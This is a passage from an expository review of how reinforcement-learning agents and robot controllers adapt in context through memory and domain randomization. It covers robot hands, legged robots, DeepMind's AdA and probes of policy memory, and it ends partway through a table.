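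Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, calculate the whole course of training for a simpler network, a single attention layer whose output is linear in its trained weights. The weights approach their final values exponentially, at a different rate in each independent direction. Inputs of d numbers require d(d + 1) weights, or 72 when d = 8. With fewer than 72 training examples, some directions are left undetermined, and training never changes the weights along them unless weight decay is used. Memorization here means fitting individual examples rather than storing a pool of tasks. Cagnetta and Christensen note that a related linear model cannot represent the memorizing solution exactly, so it never shows the later switch to memorization.

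### How far the threshold carries over to reinforcement learning

All of these experiments used supervised learning, in which the network is scored against the correct answer after every prediction. The number of training environments matters in reinforcement learning too. According to *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021), the difficulty of generalizing depends on both that number and how widely the environments vary. In a grid world that Grigsby and colleagues built, training on more environments improved adaptation to new ones, and DeepMind's adaptive agent benefited from a larger pool of tasks. But such steady improvement does not establish a threshold.

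*Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. Their AnyMDP generator creates small artificial worlds with a numbered set of states, and randomizes both the effects of actions and the rewards. Random actions are exponentially unlikely to reach the most valuable states, so the agent has to explore systematically. The model could learn new worlds from experience after training on at least 10,000 different ones, but with fewer it mostly recognized worlds it already knew. As expected from the topic model, adaptation became slower as generalization broadened.

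But Wang and colleagues trained their model to imitate an optimal policy, which the simulator had calculated with full knowledge of each world, rather than training it on reward. The experiment shows that diversity matters for sequential decisions as well as for predictions, but it remains unclear whether training on reward produces a similar threshold.

Ordinary domain randomization avoids part of the problem because it draws new values from continuous ranges, so there is no fixed set to memorize. Memorization is a risk when engineers reuse a fixed set of environments, such as the 10,000 simulated walker bodies Grigsby and colleagues used to train one of their agents. The risk depends on the number of distinct values of the quantity the policy has to infer, so a million maze layouts with the same goal count as one goal.

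### What caution costs and what it buys

*FADA* (Xie, Sobanbabu and colleagues, 2026) reports that broad randomization often makes a policy overly conservative instead of suited to the robot it runs on. The full results of Grigsby and colleagues' humanoid experiment quantify the loss. The randomized training used wind from any direction and gravity between 0.8 and 1.2 times normal. The table gives the average error in joint position, so lower is better.

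| Training | Dynamics within the training range | Dynamics outside it |
|---|---|---|
| No variation in wind or gravity | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Randomized wind and gravity | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| Randomized, plus an estimate trained to predict the next state | 125.3 | 149.3 |
| Randomized, plus an estimate trained to predict learned features of the next state | 121.5 | 145.9 |

Randomizing wind and gravity increased error by 15.5 points within the range and reduced error by 43.1 points outside it. The comparison understates the total effect of randomization, because even the policy in the top row trained with varied mass and friction.

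While getting up from the ground, the robot with the plain randomized policy moved as if the wind were coming from a particular direction and lost its balance, so "caution" is a slightly misleading word for its behavior. A compromise between environments can be wrong in every one of them. If the robot should lean 10 degrees left half the time and 10 degrees right the other half, depending on the wind, standing upright minimizes the average squared error but is always off by 10 degrees.

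The robots' inputs included a window of recent observations and actions, so access to history was apparently not enough for the policy to infer the wind. The estimates in the last two rows come from a separate network with its own training objective, which is to predict what happens next. It can do this well only if it identifies the wind and gravity.

Even a policy that uses its history can respond to new conditions only in ways it learned in simulation. Xie and colleagues therefore use about two minutes of data from the real robot to retrain the part of the policy that turns plans into motor commands, leaving the part that plans movements unchanged. One humanoid could pull a 6 kg laundry basket across a finish line only after this update.

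### When inference has no value or no evidence

Greater diversity does not help if the hidden parameter makes no difference to the best action. The most that inference can add to average reward is

E_μ[ max_π J(π, μ) ] − max_π E_μ[ J(π, μ) ],

where the second maximum is over policies without memory. The expression compares choosing the best policy for each environment with choosing one policy for all of them. For the cube of unknown weight it is 0.3 successes per attempt. For the pole balanced on a cart it is zero, so a policy that ignores the pole's length and mass is already optimal.

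The parameter must also leave a trace in what the policy observes. Grigsby and colleagues use a simple navigation task in which a point moves by the rule

s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t + w,

where w is a hidden wind. Subtracting the old position and the action from the new position gives w exactly, so one step is enough. The location of the goal affects only the reward, which away from the goal is e^(−distance). A policy that receives the reward as an input can recover its distance from the goal, and three readings from points that are not on one line fix the location. If the policy receives only its position, nothing it observes depends on where the goal is. It could still learn to infer the wind, but no amount of memory or variety in training would let it infer the goal.

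Finally, the parameter has to stay fixed long enough for the policy to use what it learns. If someone picks the 20% or 80% coin at random before every toss, past tosses carry no information about the next one, and the cautious prediction of 50% is the best. If each coin stays for two tosses, a head on the first raises the probability of a head on the second to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The prediction can approach the coin's true bias only if the coin stays for many tosses.

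## Robot controllers that identify their own physics

Mass and friction usually affect both a robot's best action and its observable motion, and they tend to stay the same for a whole run, so a controller should benefit from inferring them. Experiments since 2017 have shown that controllers with memory adjust to their physics within seconds. It is harder to establish how much of their success comes from identifying the physics, because memory and randomization also help in other ways.

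### A pushing arm with a recurrent branch

Peng and colleagues split their puck-pushing policy into two branches. The recurrent branch receives the current state and the previous action, which together provide evidence about the dynamics. The memoryless branch receives the current state and the puck's target position. The researchers left the target out of the recurrent branch because it provides no information about friction or mass.

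During training, the mass of each part of the arm ranged from a quarter of its normal value to four times that value, and joint damping went up to 20 times its normal value. On the real arm, the recurrent policy succeeded in 25 of 28 attempts. A policy that received the last eight states and actions instead of a recurrent memory succeeded in 14 of 20, and a memoryless one in 8 of 12. A memoryless policy trained without randomization failed all ten attempts.

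These samples are small, and four more successes would have brought the eight-step policy level with the recurrent one. In simulation the two were close, at 87% and 91%. The evidence that randomization matters is much stronger than the evidence that one kind of memory works better than another.

Randomization taught the policy to identify physics, but it also made the policy more robust. When Peng and colleagues stopped varying the puck's friction during training, success on the real arm fell from 89% to 48%. When they removed the simulated sensor noise, it fell to 25%. A policy cannot infer noise that changes at every step, so the benefit of training with that noise must be robustness. In another test, they stuck a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, and the recurrent policy still succeeded 91% of the time. This result doesn't show whether the policy detected the changed friction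 or pushed in a way that works on many surfaces.

### What memory added to the block-turning hand

Andrychowicz and colleagues scored their robot hand by the number of rotations it completed in a row. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on one rotation, or completed 50 rotations. Over ten trials on the real hand, the policy with memory had a median of 13. A memoryless policy had a median of 3.5, or 3 if the network that estimated future reward during training also lacked memory. The memoryless policies often got stuck and ran out of time.

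Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained policies in a simulator with no randomization, where those with and without memory learned equally fast and reached the same performance. So turning a block does not in itself require memory, and memory gives an advantage only when the simulator varies. This doesn't prove that the policy uses memory to identify physics, because the randomized simulator also added sensor noise, delayed actions and made position markers briefly drop out, and memory could help by compensating for these faults. Probes can predict the block's size from the policy's memory, which is more direct evidence that the memory holds physical information.

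Another weakness of the comparison on the real hand is that the team tested the policies at different times. The hand broke often, and repairs changed its behaviour. When Akkaya and colleagues ran the 2018 policy again in 2019, after changes to both the hand and the simulation, its median was 2 instead of 13. That drop is about as large as the one attributed to losing memory. But memory also helped in simulation, where the hand doesn't wear out.

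The evidence for randomization is better controlled, because the team interleaved those trials on the same robot. Without randomized physics, the median fell from 13 to 2, and without any randomization it fell to 0. Learning to turn the block took about 100 years of simulated experience with full randomization, compared with about 3 years without any.

### Automatic domain randomization

The engineers of the 2018 hand chose its randomization ranges themselves and spent months tuning them. Akkaya and colleagues replaced this work with automatic domain randomization, which widens the ranges as the policy improves. It works as follows:

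1. Set the lower and upper edges of every parameter's range to the same value, based on measurements of the real robot. At this point there is only one environment.
2. Pick a parameter at random, and pick one edge of its range. Hold the parameter at that edge and draw all the others from their current ranges.
3. Run the policy in the resulting environment and record how many goals it achieves.
4. Once enough results have accumulated for that edge, average them. If the average is above an upper threshold, move the edge outward by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move the edge inward. Otherwise leave it where it is.
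5. Repeat these tests throughout training, alongside ordinary runs that draw every parameter from within its current range.

By the end of training, gravity, for example, ranged from 6 to 14 m/s², or about 0.6 to 1.4 times its standard value of 9.8. The procedure tests the edge of one parameter's range at a time, so good average performance there doesn't establish that the policy can cope when many parameters are extreme at once.

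Akkaya and colleagues found that policies trained from scratch on fixed randomization ranges learned more slowly than the one whose ranges widened gradually, and the widest fixed ranges took the longest. They suspect that with a hard enough task and enough variation, a policy trained on fixed ranges would never start learning, because it would hardly ever earn a reward.

Akkaya and colleagues hypothesize that, as with the transformers' task pools, a policy will adapt once its environments are too varied for it to memorize. Their results on the block-turning task are consistent with this. They measure the breadth of randomization by the average logarithm of the ranges' widths, so an increase of 0.7 means the ranges are about twice as wide.

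| Randomization | Breadth | Median rotations in simulation | Median rotations on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | −0.348 or less | 50 | 1 |
| Automatic, early in training | −0.881 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Automatic, after 4 days | −0.135 | 50 | 2 |
| Automatic, after 14 days | 0.126 | 50 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, long run | 0.305 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Automatic, broadest long run | 0.393 | 50 | 42 |

The jump from 1 to 42 overstates the effect of the method, because the broadest policy also trained for much longer and with more computing power. The fair comparison is between the manual policy and the automatic one after 14 days, which had the same architecture and nearly identical training time. The manual policy's median was 1, and the automatic policy's was 11.5. But the manual ranges dated from the 2018 hand, and nobody had retuned them for the new hardware. Avoiding that retuning is arguably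 the point of an automatic method, but the result doesn't show what careful manual tuning could have achieved.

The simulated scores did not predict the difference. The simulated test used the manual ranges, and the manual policy reached a median of 50 there, the maximum, but a median of only one rotation on the real hand.

### Solving the Rubik's cube

A Rubik's cube is much harder to simulate than a block, and Akkaya and colleagues made only a rudimentary attempt to match their simulated cube to the real one. Standard software computed how to solve the cube, and the policy received the moves one at a time. Each move was either a 90-degree turn of the top face or a flip of the cube that put a different face on top.

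In each of ten trials, the hand started with a solved cube and tried to scramble it through a fixed sequence of 26 face turns and 17 flips, which is as difficult as solving it from that scramble. Almost all scrambles need fewer than 26 quarter-turns, so this was close to the hardest case. The best policy completed at least half of the sequence in six trials and the whole sequence in two. The policy with manual randomization never completed half of the sequence, and it completed a median of two moves.

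For those results, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. When the system used only cameras, the same policy completed half the sequence in two trials and never finished it. Much of the remaining difficulty was therefore in tracking the cube with cameras rather than in manipulating it.

The real hand seemed most likely to drop the cube early in a trial or after being stuck on a difficult turn for a while. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the controller's memory had not yet captured the cube's dynamics early in a trial, and that it lost them when the cube barely moved for several seconds. They did not quantify either pattern on the robot.

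### Disrupting the policy in the middle of a trial

A policy that identifies its physics during a trial should get faster with practice and slow down again if it loses its memory or the physics changes. Akkaya and colleagues tested this in 10,000 simulated trials in which the only task was to flip the cube up to 50 times. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later flips took about 4 seconds. The policy was also much more likely to fail during the first few flips than later.

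The researchers then interrupted trials after the 10th and 30th flips. When they erased the policy's memory but kept the physics the same, the next flip took noticeably longer, and later flips got faster again. The policy rarely failed after this interruption, probably because the hand already held the cube in a good position.

Changing the physics without clearing the policy's memory slowed the policy in a similar way but also made it fail more often. An outdated memory appears to be worse than an empty one, because the policy keeps taking actions that suited the old environment.

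Disabling a random joint made the policy's failure rate jump and then gradually decline, but the policy never did quite as well as in trials where the joint was broken from the start. Akkaya and colleagues give two possible explanations. The policy's memory may have settled on a description of an intact hand that later evidence could not fully overwrite, or the policy may have had less experience with the broken joint, since in the comparison trials it had at least ten more flips to learn about it.

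The 1.6-second improvement probably overstates what the policy gains by learning about physics. Every trial begins with the cube in a random position, so some of the early gain comes from working it into a better grip. Erasing the memory mid-trial helps separate the two effects because it leaves the grip unchanged, and the flip after the erasure was still much faster than the first flip of a trial. The erasure also removes information about the cube's current motion, since the policy receives positions but not velocities. However, the policy can recover that information within a few 0.08-second steps, a short time compared with a flip.

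For the average flip times, Akkaya and colleagues counted only trials that reached all 50 flips. Otherwise, a policy that learned nothing could have appeared to improve. Suppose half the simulated environments are easy, with flips that take 4 seconds and never fail, and half are hard, with flips that take 6 seconds and fail 10% of the time. The first flip takes 5 seconds on average. By the 20th flip, most of the hard trials have ended, and the average for the remaining trials is about 4.2 seconds, although no trial has become faster. Counting only complete trials keeps the set of environments the same from the first flip to the last. However, the times then describe only environments in which the policy could complete 50 flips, so the researchers reported failure rates separately.

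The failure rates don't have the same protection. If trials in hard environments end early, the failure rate among the remaining trials falls without any learning. Drawing new physics also brings hard environments back, so failures would rise somewhat after that interruption even if the policy had no memory to mislead it. The changes in flip time are therefore better evidence of adaptation.

### Estimating the environment with a separate network

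A recurrent policy trained on reward learns to use the information in its history only through that reward. Another design trains a separate estimator to extract the information. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) developed a widely used version called rapid motor adaptation and tested it on a four-legged robot.

Training has two phases, both in simulation. In the first, an encoder compresses 17 facts about the environment into a code of eight numbers. These facts include the load on the robot's back, the strength of each motor and the friction of the ground. The walking policy receives the code along with the robot's state. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so the code learns to keep the information about the environment that helps the robot walk.

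The real robot has no access to those 17 facts, so in the second phase another network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate the code from the last half-second of states and actions. This is ordinary supervised learning, because the simulator can supply the correct code for every moment. The training data come from walks in which the policy relies on the module's own estimates, which are essentially random at first. If the data came only from walks with the correct code, the module would never learn what the history looks like when the robot is stumbling.

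In simulated tests that changed the environment about once a second, this design succeeded in 73.5% of runs, close to the 76.2% of a policy that received the true code. An ordinary randomized policy with no code succeeded in 62.4%, and a version that estimated the physical parameters themselves succeeded in 56.5%. Different parameters can affect the robot's movement in nearly the same way, as a heavier load and weaker motors might, and half a second of walking may not be enough to tell them apart. The policy often doesn't need that distinction, as long as the code leads to the right action.

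Kumar and colleagues also had the real robot cross an oily plastic sheet with plastic wrapped around its feet, and it succeeded in 90% of attempts. In one recorded run, two of the eight numbers in the code changed when the robot began to slip. They stayed changed after its gait recovered, which suggests that the code reflected the slippery surface and not just the stumble.

This design does not train the robot to act in order to learn about its environment, which a recurrent policy trained on reward could in principle learn to do. During the first phase, the policy always receives the correct code, so gathering information never earns it more reward. The second phase trains only the estimator. The finished robot therefore learns about its surroundings only from its normal walking. This matters little for friction, which affects every step, but it would be a serious limitation for a parameter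 that shows up only when the robot deliberately tests for it.

It is not obvious what the estimator should learn. Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, tested three ways of training the estimator by having a real arm push boxes of different weights across different surfaces. One estimator learned to output the true physical parameters, one learned an encoding that helped a second network predict the next state, and one learned through the policy's training loss. The baseline was a policy that saw only the current state.

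When the weight and the surface varied, the policy without an estimator succeeded in 69% of real pushes. The policy using the estimator trained on true parameters reached only 71%, while those using the other two reached 78%. Varying the boxes' centre of mass as well made the task much harder. Success fell to 32% without an estimator and 48% with the next-state estimator. With the estimator trained on true parameters, it was 33%, but the policy earned less reward than the one without an estimator, contrary to the claim in the paper's summary that context helped in every setting. Success with the third estimator averaged 31%, but results varied widely because one of its three training runs failed even in simulation.

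Together with the four-legged robot's results, this suggests that a controller usually does better with a summary of how physics affects its movements than with a list of physical quantities. The experiment doesn't show whether an explicit estimator works better than an implicit one, because the policy without an estimator also had no memory.

*PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that comparison, though only in simulation. It starts with an agent that has a recurrent memory and learns a predictive model of its environment, and adds a module trained to estimate the hidden parameters. In one task, a robot arm has to put heavy objects on the left and light ones on the right. The original agent scored 168 and the version with the estimator scored 555. Evidently the original agent's general-purpose memory did not infer the objects' weight, even though the reward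 depended on it. The result also contrasts with the pattern from the real robots, because here the estimator learned the true parameters and did very well. Each task had only one or two hidden parameters, so there were far fewer to confuse with one another.

### Longer memories and many bodies

The adaptation module of Kumar and colleagues uses half a second of history, which is enough to detect a slippery floor but may be too little to identify what kind of body the policy is controlling. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a single transformer policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The architecture can carry information forward for many seconds, up to about 18 in the paper's example. Its memory also persists between trials, so if the robot falls, the record of the fall is still in its context when it tries again.

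The policy was tested in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set. The score measures progress toward a goal on rough ground, and the best possible score is 1.

| Policy | Average score on ten unseen robots |
|---|---|
| Long-context transformer, first attempt | 0.96 |
| Long-context transformer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| Transformer given a description of the body, with a short context | 0.78 |
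| Recurrent network trained in the same way | 0.37 |
| Separate expert trained on each robot | 0.99 |

The policy with a long context did better than one that received a description of the robot's body but had a memory of only 64 steps. Practice helped most on a two-legged robot without ankle joints, where the score rose from 0.87 to 0.96. The recurrent network did poorly. It trained on the same robots and could in principle have stored the same information, but it didn't learn to use it well, which suggests that different forms of memory shouldn't be treated as equivalent.

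The researchers altered real robots in ways that were not included in the policy's training. When they locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot, it tipped forward, then shifted its weight and walked on three legs after two or three seconds. After they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before swinging its thighs widely enough to move forward. They also had a robot walk on two legs without ankle motors. This body was so unstable that the robot fell almost immediately on its first attempt, but by the third it walked steadily. These demonstrations show that such adaptation is possible, but without counted trials they don't show how reliable it is.

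All of this adaptation happens with fixed weights. Xie and colleagues (2026) also update some of their humanoids' weights after deployment, so their method goes beyond in-context adaptation. They update only the network that turns the planner's predictions into motor commands. Every movement of the real robot provides a training example for that network, because it pairs a command with the motion that followed. The update needs no reward or demonstration of good behaviour, so even a clumsy run provides useful data.

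Xie and colleagues tested this on a slope and on pulling a loaded laundry basket, with five trials of each. A policy that relied only on its recent history failed every trial. Their policy succeeded in 20% of trials on each task before the update, and in 80% on the slope and 100% with the basket afterwards. In simulation, the update improved tracking with loads of up to 20 kg, although the training range had ended at 6 kg. At 30 kg, the robot fell too soon to collect useful data.

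These policies had only 30 steps of history, or 0.6 seconds. The experiment shows that retraining on about two minutes of data can succeed where a short memory fails, but it does not show whether a memory of many seconds could also succeed without changing any weights.

In another simulated test, a robot arm reached for fixed targets while carrying different weights. The planner predicted nearly the same joint positions whether the load was 0 or 5 kg, and only the commands needed to reach them had to change. As in the other robot experiments, the operator supplied the target, so the robot didn't have to infer what anyone wanted in order to adapt.

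## Agents that adapt to new layouts and hidden rules

Unlike friction, a rule that makes two objects vanish when they touch has no effect until the agent brings them together. To adapt to hidden rules or an unfamiliar layout, an agent has to learn how to explore as well as how to use what it finds.

### RL² and the second attempt at a maze

Duan and colleagues gave a recurrent network the information that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm would use. At each step, the network receives the new observation, its previous action, the resulting reward, and a flag that marks the end of a trial. Training maximizes total reward over all the trials in an episode.

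In the maze experiment, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.04 for every step. It trained on 1,000 small mazes, with two trials in each. The researchers then tested it on 1,000 new mazes. They also tried larger mazes and up to five trials per maze, neither of which had occurred in training.

| Trial | Average path, small mazes | Average path, large mazes | Success, small | Success, large |
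|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4 steps | 180.1 steps | 99.3% | 97.1% |
| 2 | 39.1 | 151.8 | 99.6% | 96.7% |
| 3 | 42.6 | 169.3 | 99.7% | 95.8% |
| 4 | 43.5 | 162.3 | 99.4% | 95.6% |
| 5 | 43.9 | 169.3 | 99.6% | 96.1% |

The agent's success rate barely changed, because it nearly always found the target on its first trial. Its successful paths became shorter, by a quarter in small mazes and by about a sixth in large ones. The second path was at least as short as the first in 91.7% of small mazes and 71.4% of large ones. An agent that forgot everything between trials would do this slightly more than half the time, so the effect in large mazes is fairly modest. Even in small mazes, the agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again. These figures come from the best of several training runs, and results varied greatly with the network's starting weights.

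A simpler experiment suggests that the agent was limited by its training rather than its memory. The agent had 500 pulls on 50 slot machines with unknown payout rates. It won 438.9 times on average, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index, a strategy mathematicians designed for this problem. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate that strategy, it did as well as the strategy itself. The network could evidently store and use the information it needed, but training on reward had not found the best way to do so.

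### What AdA is told and what it has to discover

DeepMind's adaptive agent, AdA, uses the same basic set-up in a much larger space of tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* places it in a simulated 3D environment called XLand, where it can move around and pick up cubes, spheres and pyramids. At each step AdA receives:

- a low-resolution image of what is in front of it
- an encoding of the goal, such as holding a black cube
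- its previous action and previous reward
- the visible parts of the rules, with markers in place of the hidden parts
- the time left in the trial and the number of trials left.

The rules, called production rules, remove some objects and create others when a condition holds. The designers can hide a whole rule, one of the objects in it, or the relation that triggers it (near, touching, held or in sight). AdA is told that a hidden rule exists but has to discover the missing parts by acting. It also has to find out where things are, since it sees only what is in front of it.

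DeepMind's software generates a training task by choosing a goal and then adding one to four rules that the agent must trigger to produce the objects it needs. It also adds distracting objects and dead-end rules, which can use up an essential object. An agent that triggers every rule it can will often make the task unsolvable, so it helps to remember which combinations failed.

Only AdA's starting direction changes between trials. AdA earns reward for every moment the goal is satisfied, so it earns some by finding a solution and more by reaching that solution sooner in the next trial.

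### Memory and curriculum

AdA's memory is a transformer that can draw on about 1,800 past steps, enough for six trials of the maximum length. A plain recurrent network of the same size, which has to compress everything into one state that it keeps overwriting, failed to adapt. Its performance rose most of the way to the transformer's when it could look back at 64 stored states, one from every eighth step. The important difference therefore seems to be access to particular past moments. This may be why simple recurrent memory was enough for OpenAI's robot hand but not for AdA. A cube's size affects every movement of the hand, whereas the evidence for a hidden rule may be a single event several hundred steps ago.

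Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to learn much from, so a curriculum selects tasks at the edge of AdA's ability. It keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks on which AdA predicts its own future reward least accurately. One time in five, AdA trains on a task from the archive. Otherwise, the system evaluates a new random task and adds it to the archive if its prediction error is larger than the smallest error in the archive. Only errors in the last trial count, because large errors in earlier trials may just mean that AdA is still exploring. Training on tasks chosen uniformly at random gave much worse results, both on the first trial and after practice.

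For the first four billion steps of training, the largest versions also learned to match the choices of a smaller, already trained agent. Without this help, a large transformer did worse than a small one.

### How much AdA improves with practice

DeepMind tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks whose combinations of goals and rules had not occurred in training. A score of 1 means that AdA earned as much reward in its last trial as the best result from a copy trained further on the test tasks. With more trials, AdA improved on over 80% of the tasks. According to the conference version of the paper, it scored above 0.8 on 40% of the tasks with one trial and on 72% with 13. The gain was largest on hard tasks. The score that AdA reached or exceeded on four fifths of the tasks rose from 0.04 to 0.61.

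This improvement must have come from memory, because the weights were fixed and the world reset between trials. Knowing how much time remains doesn't explain it, since each score comes from the last trial of an episode, when AdA is always told that no more trials will follow. But the test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how AdA would perform on kinds of task that the generator rarely produces.

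The team wrote 30 tasks by hand and compared AdA with 100 people, who first practised on 23 other tasks. AdA's median score rose with more trials at least as steeply as the people's. This supports the claim in the paper's title about the speed of adaptation, but it doesn't show who was better overall, because the players reported lag that may have lowered their scores. The players also had a lifetime of experience with objects, while AdA had trained for 100 billion steps.

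AdA also did better after training on a pool of 25 billion tasks than on one of 200 million, especially with the larger of two networks, which was apparently more prone to overfit the smaller pool. The small pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 sets of goals and rules, and the large one combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 sets. Since both factors grew at once, the experiment can't show whether AdA benefited more from new layouts or from new rules.

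How long these agents keep improving also depends on how many trials they trained with. The maze agent trained with two trials and stopped improving after the second. AdA trained with up to six and kept improving up to 13, but not beyond. When the researchers trained it with up to 24 trials and extended its memory, it continued to adapt in episodes lasting more than half an hour. Extending the memory alone didn't help.

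### "Wrong Pair Disappears", trial by trial

In one of the hand-made tasks, AdA has to hold a black cube, but there is no black cube in the world at the start. Two hidden rules apply. One creates the cube when the right objects come together, and the other destroys objects that AdA needs to make it. The layout makes exploration risky, because some drops are one-way and much of the world is out of sight. DeepMind shows the following episode, with trials of 20 seconds:

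1. In the first trial, AdA has no experience of the task. It tries a combination that triggers the destructive rule and reaches a dead end. It scores 0, and nothing it does in the rest of the trial can produce the cube.
2. In the second trial, the objects are back in place and AdA's memory still covers the first trial. It finds the combination that creates the black cube, picks the cube up and scores 13.
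3. In the third trial, AdA goes back to the combination that worked and carries it out more efficiently. It holds the cube for longer and scores 16.

A single episode like this could be luck, since a random second guess might also succeed. AdA's average score on this task, over 50 repetitions for each number of trials, is better evidence. The average rises as AdA gets more trials, and with eight trials it comes close to the score of a copy trained further on the hand-made tasks.

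Four other tasks show the need for inference even more clearly. According to the project's website, they look identical to AdA on the first step, with the same world, objects and number of hidden rules. But one requires AdA to bring together two objects of the same colour, while another requires it to destroy a black sphere before creating the object it needs, so no fixed sequence of actions can be best for all four.

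### Limits of AdA's adaptation

AdA failed at a task called "Spacer Tool", which people could solve. Two objects must end up close together, but each is destroyed if AdA lifts or touches it. The solution is to push them with a third object. Such tool use was extremely rare in training. Watching a person's demonstration helped AdA with some other tasks but not with this one. Memory lets the agent select and combine behaviours it learned in training, but doesn't easily let it learn a new one.

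AdA had a different problem in two navigation tasks that shared a layout, with a black cube down the left path and a yellow cube down the right. When the goal was the yellow cube, AdA tended to keep exploring the left path for several trials and earned nothing, even though it had been told the goal. The researchers suggest that training had given it a bias toward either black cubes or objects on its left. The two tasks can't separate these explanations, because the black cube was always on the left.

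AdA also doesn't seem to plan its exploration around how many trials it has. Its first-trial scores were almost identical whether it had one trial in total or eight. An ideal agent with eight trials might accept a lower score in the first to learn something it could use in the other seven, as in the earlier example of hefting the cube. That behaviour may not have been worthwhile in these tasks, or training may have discouraged it by weighting early rewards more heavily than later ones.

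DeepMind describes AdA's behaviour as "hypothesis-driven exploration", which fits what an observer sees. AdA tries a combination, avoids it if it fails, and repeats it if it works. But an agent could do this by representing several possible rules and testing them, or by following a learned habit of not repeating failed combinations. Scores and recorded paths can't show which of these the agent does, or whether it searches through possible plans. Moeini and colleagues likewise treat it as a hypothesis that such networks run a reinforcement learning algorithm internally.

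### Agents since 2025

Some newer agents for generated worlds improve mainly by retraining. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that experience collected by its SIMA 2 agent can train a more capable successor. This changes the weights between versions, so it is not evidence that the agent adapts within an episode.

*From Memories to Maps* (2025) does provide such evidence in simple navigation tasks. After encountering the reward once, its meta-trained transformer often went straight to it, a clearer example of what the maze agent did on its second trial. The transformer also did better than standard learning algorithms given the same experience, which is unsurprising because those algorithms started with no information about what the tasks had in common.

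Researchers now use the same kind of training for language models. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), a model trained across several attempts played Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Allowing three attempts instead of one raised its success rate by 13.5%, compared with less than 5% for models that relied on prompting or ordinary reinforcement learning. Part of this gain may come from trying more varied solutions rather than from learning from failures. The model's attempts varied more than those of models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and three different guesses are more likely to include a correct one than three similar guesses.

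*EvoBelief* (2026) explicitly builds hypothesis testing into its agent. The agent uses a language model to propose rules about a grid world, runs experiments to test them, and acts on those with enough support. In worlds where a hidden rule contradicted the model's expectations, the agent succeeded 79% of the time during development. Without active experiments, it succeeded 0.4% of the time, because its rules never gained independent support.

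XLand-MiniGrid, a simplified grid version of XLand, gives the agent less help than AdA received. According to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent is told neither the rules nor the goal, and receives a single reward at the end if it meets the goal. It has to work out the task from the objects it sees and the effects of its actions.

A result from this environment also shows that the benefit of memory is easy to misread. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained agents to pick up a red ball in small mazes within 32 steps, with the same goal every time. A recurrent agent beat a memoryless one by 25 percentage points, but a memoryless network of the same size came within 3.3 points of the recurrent agent once it received the current time step as an input. Most of the apparent advantage of memory therefore came from counting steps.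 AdA receives the time directly, so step counting can't explain its improvement over trials. Still, it would be worth testing a memoryless agent with the time step as an input wherever a recurrent agent beats a memoryless one under a time limit.

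## Reading beliefs about the environment from a policy's memory

An agent that adapts must keep some trace of its earlier experience, but its scores and movements don't show what that trace contains. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small model trained to predict a hidden quantity from the policy's internal activations. It is tempting to conclude from a successful probe that the policy "knows" the quantity. That conclusion mixes up three claims, which are easiest to see with the gripper that lifts cubes of unknown weight:

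- **Information about the weight is decodable.** Some model can predict the weight from the gripper's memory better than chance.
- **The memory has the form of a belief.** It holds the odds that the cube is light, and two histories that give the same odds leave it in the same state.
- **The policy uses the information to act.** Changing the stored odds would change the grip.

A gripper that only recorded every lift would satisfy the first claim but not the second. A gripper could also estimate the odds correctly and still grip every cube firmly.

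### The robot hand's probes

Akkaya and colleagues probed the policies that turned a block and a Rubik's cube with OpenAI's robot hand. They ran the policies in simulated environments that differed in cube size, cube mass, gravity and the length of a time step. The policies were not given these values explicitly during training. Akkaya and colleagues saved the contents of the recurrent memory after 0.08, 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 seconds. They then trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 units to predict from the saved memory whether a parameter was above or below its average, and tested it on new environments.

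At the start of a run, the probe did little better than guessing. As the hand manipulated the cube, accuracy rose above 80% for size but stayed between 50% and 60% for mass. If both answers are equally likely, a yes-or-no question starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, and a probe that is right 80% of the time removes at least 0.28 bits. The accuracy for mass may not reflect any information about mass in the policy's memory. The simulated Rubik's cubes weighed between 36 and 158 grams, with a stated average of 90. If the masses were spread evenly over that range, 56% of the cubes were heavier than average, and a probe that always answered "heavier" would be right 56% of the time.

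To get a finer measure, Akkaya and colleagues divided the range of cube sizes into eight equal bins, each about 2 mm wide, and trained a probe to give each bin a probability. The uncertainty in such a set of probabilities is its entropy,

H = −Σ p_i · log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the probability of bin i. Eight equally likely bins give log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and each halving of the possibilities removes one bit. The entropy fell by about 0.9 bits in less than five seconds and then levelled off at about 2 bits, which is the uncertainty of four equally likely bins. In effect, the probe could narrow the cube's size to about half of the range. The timing fits the hand's slow first flip.

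However, this entropy measures the probe's confidence, not its accuracy. A probe that was certain of the wrong bin would have an entropy of zero. Akkaya and colleagues also trained the probe only on memories from 4.8 seconds into a run, so its readings at other times depend on how well it generalizes. A safer measure would subtract the probe's average prediction error on new environments, in bits, from the original 3 bits, because the result could not exceed the information in the memory.

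They also compared policies trained with different amounts of randomization, using the probe for block size at 4.8 seconds.

| Randomization | Breadth | Training time | Probe accuracy |
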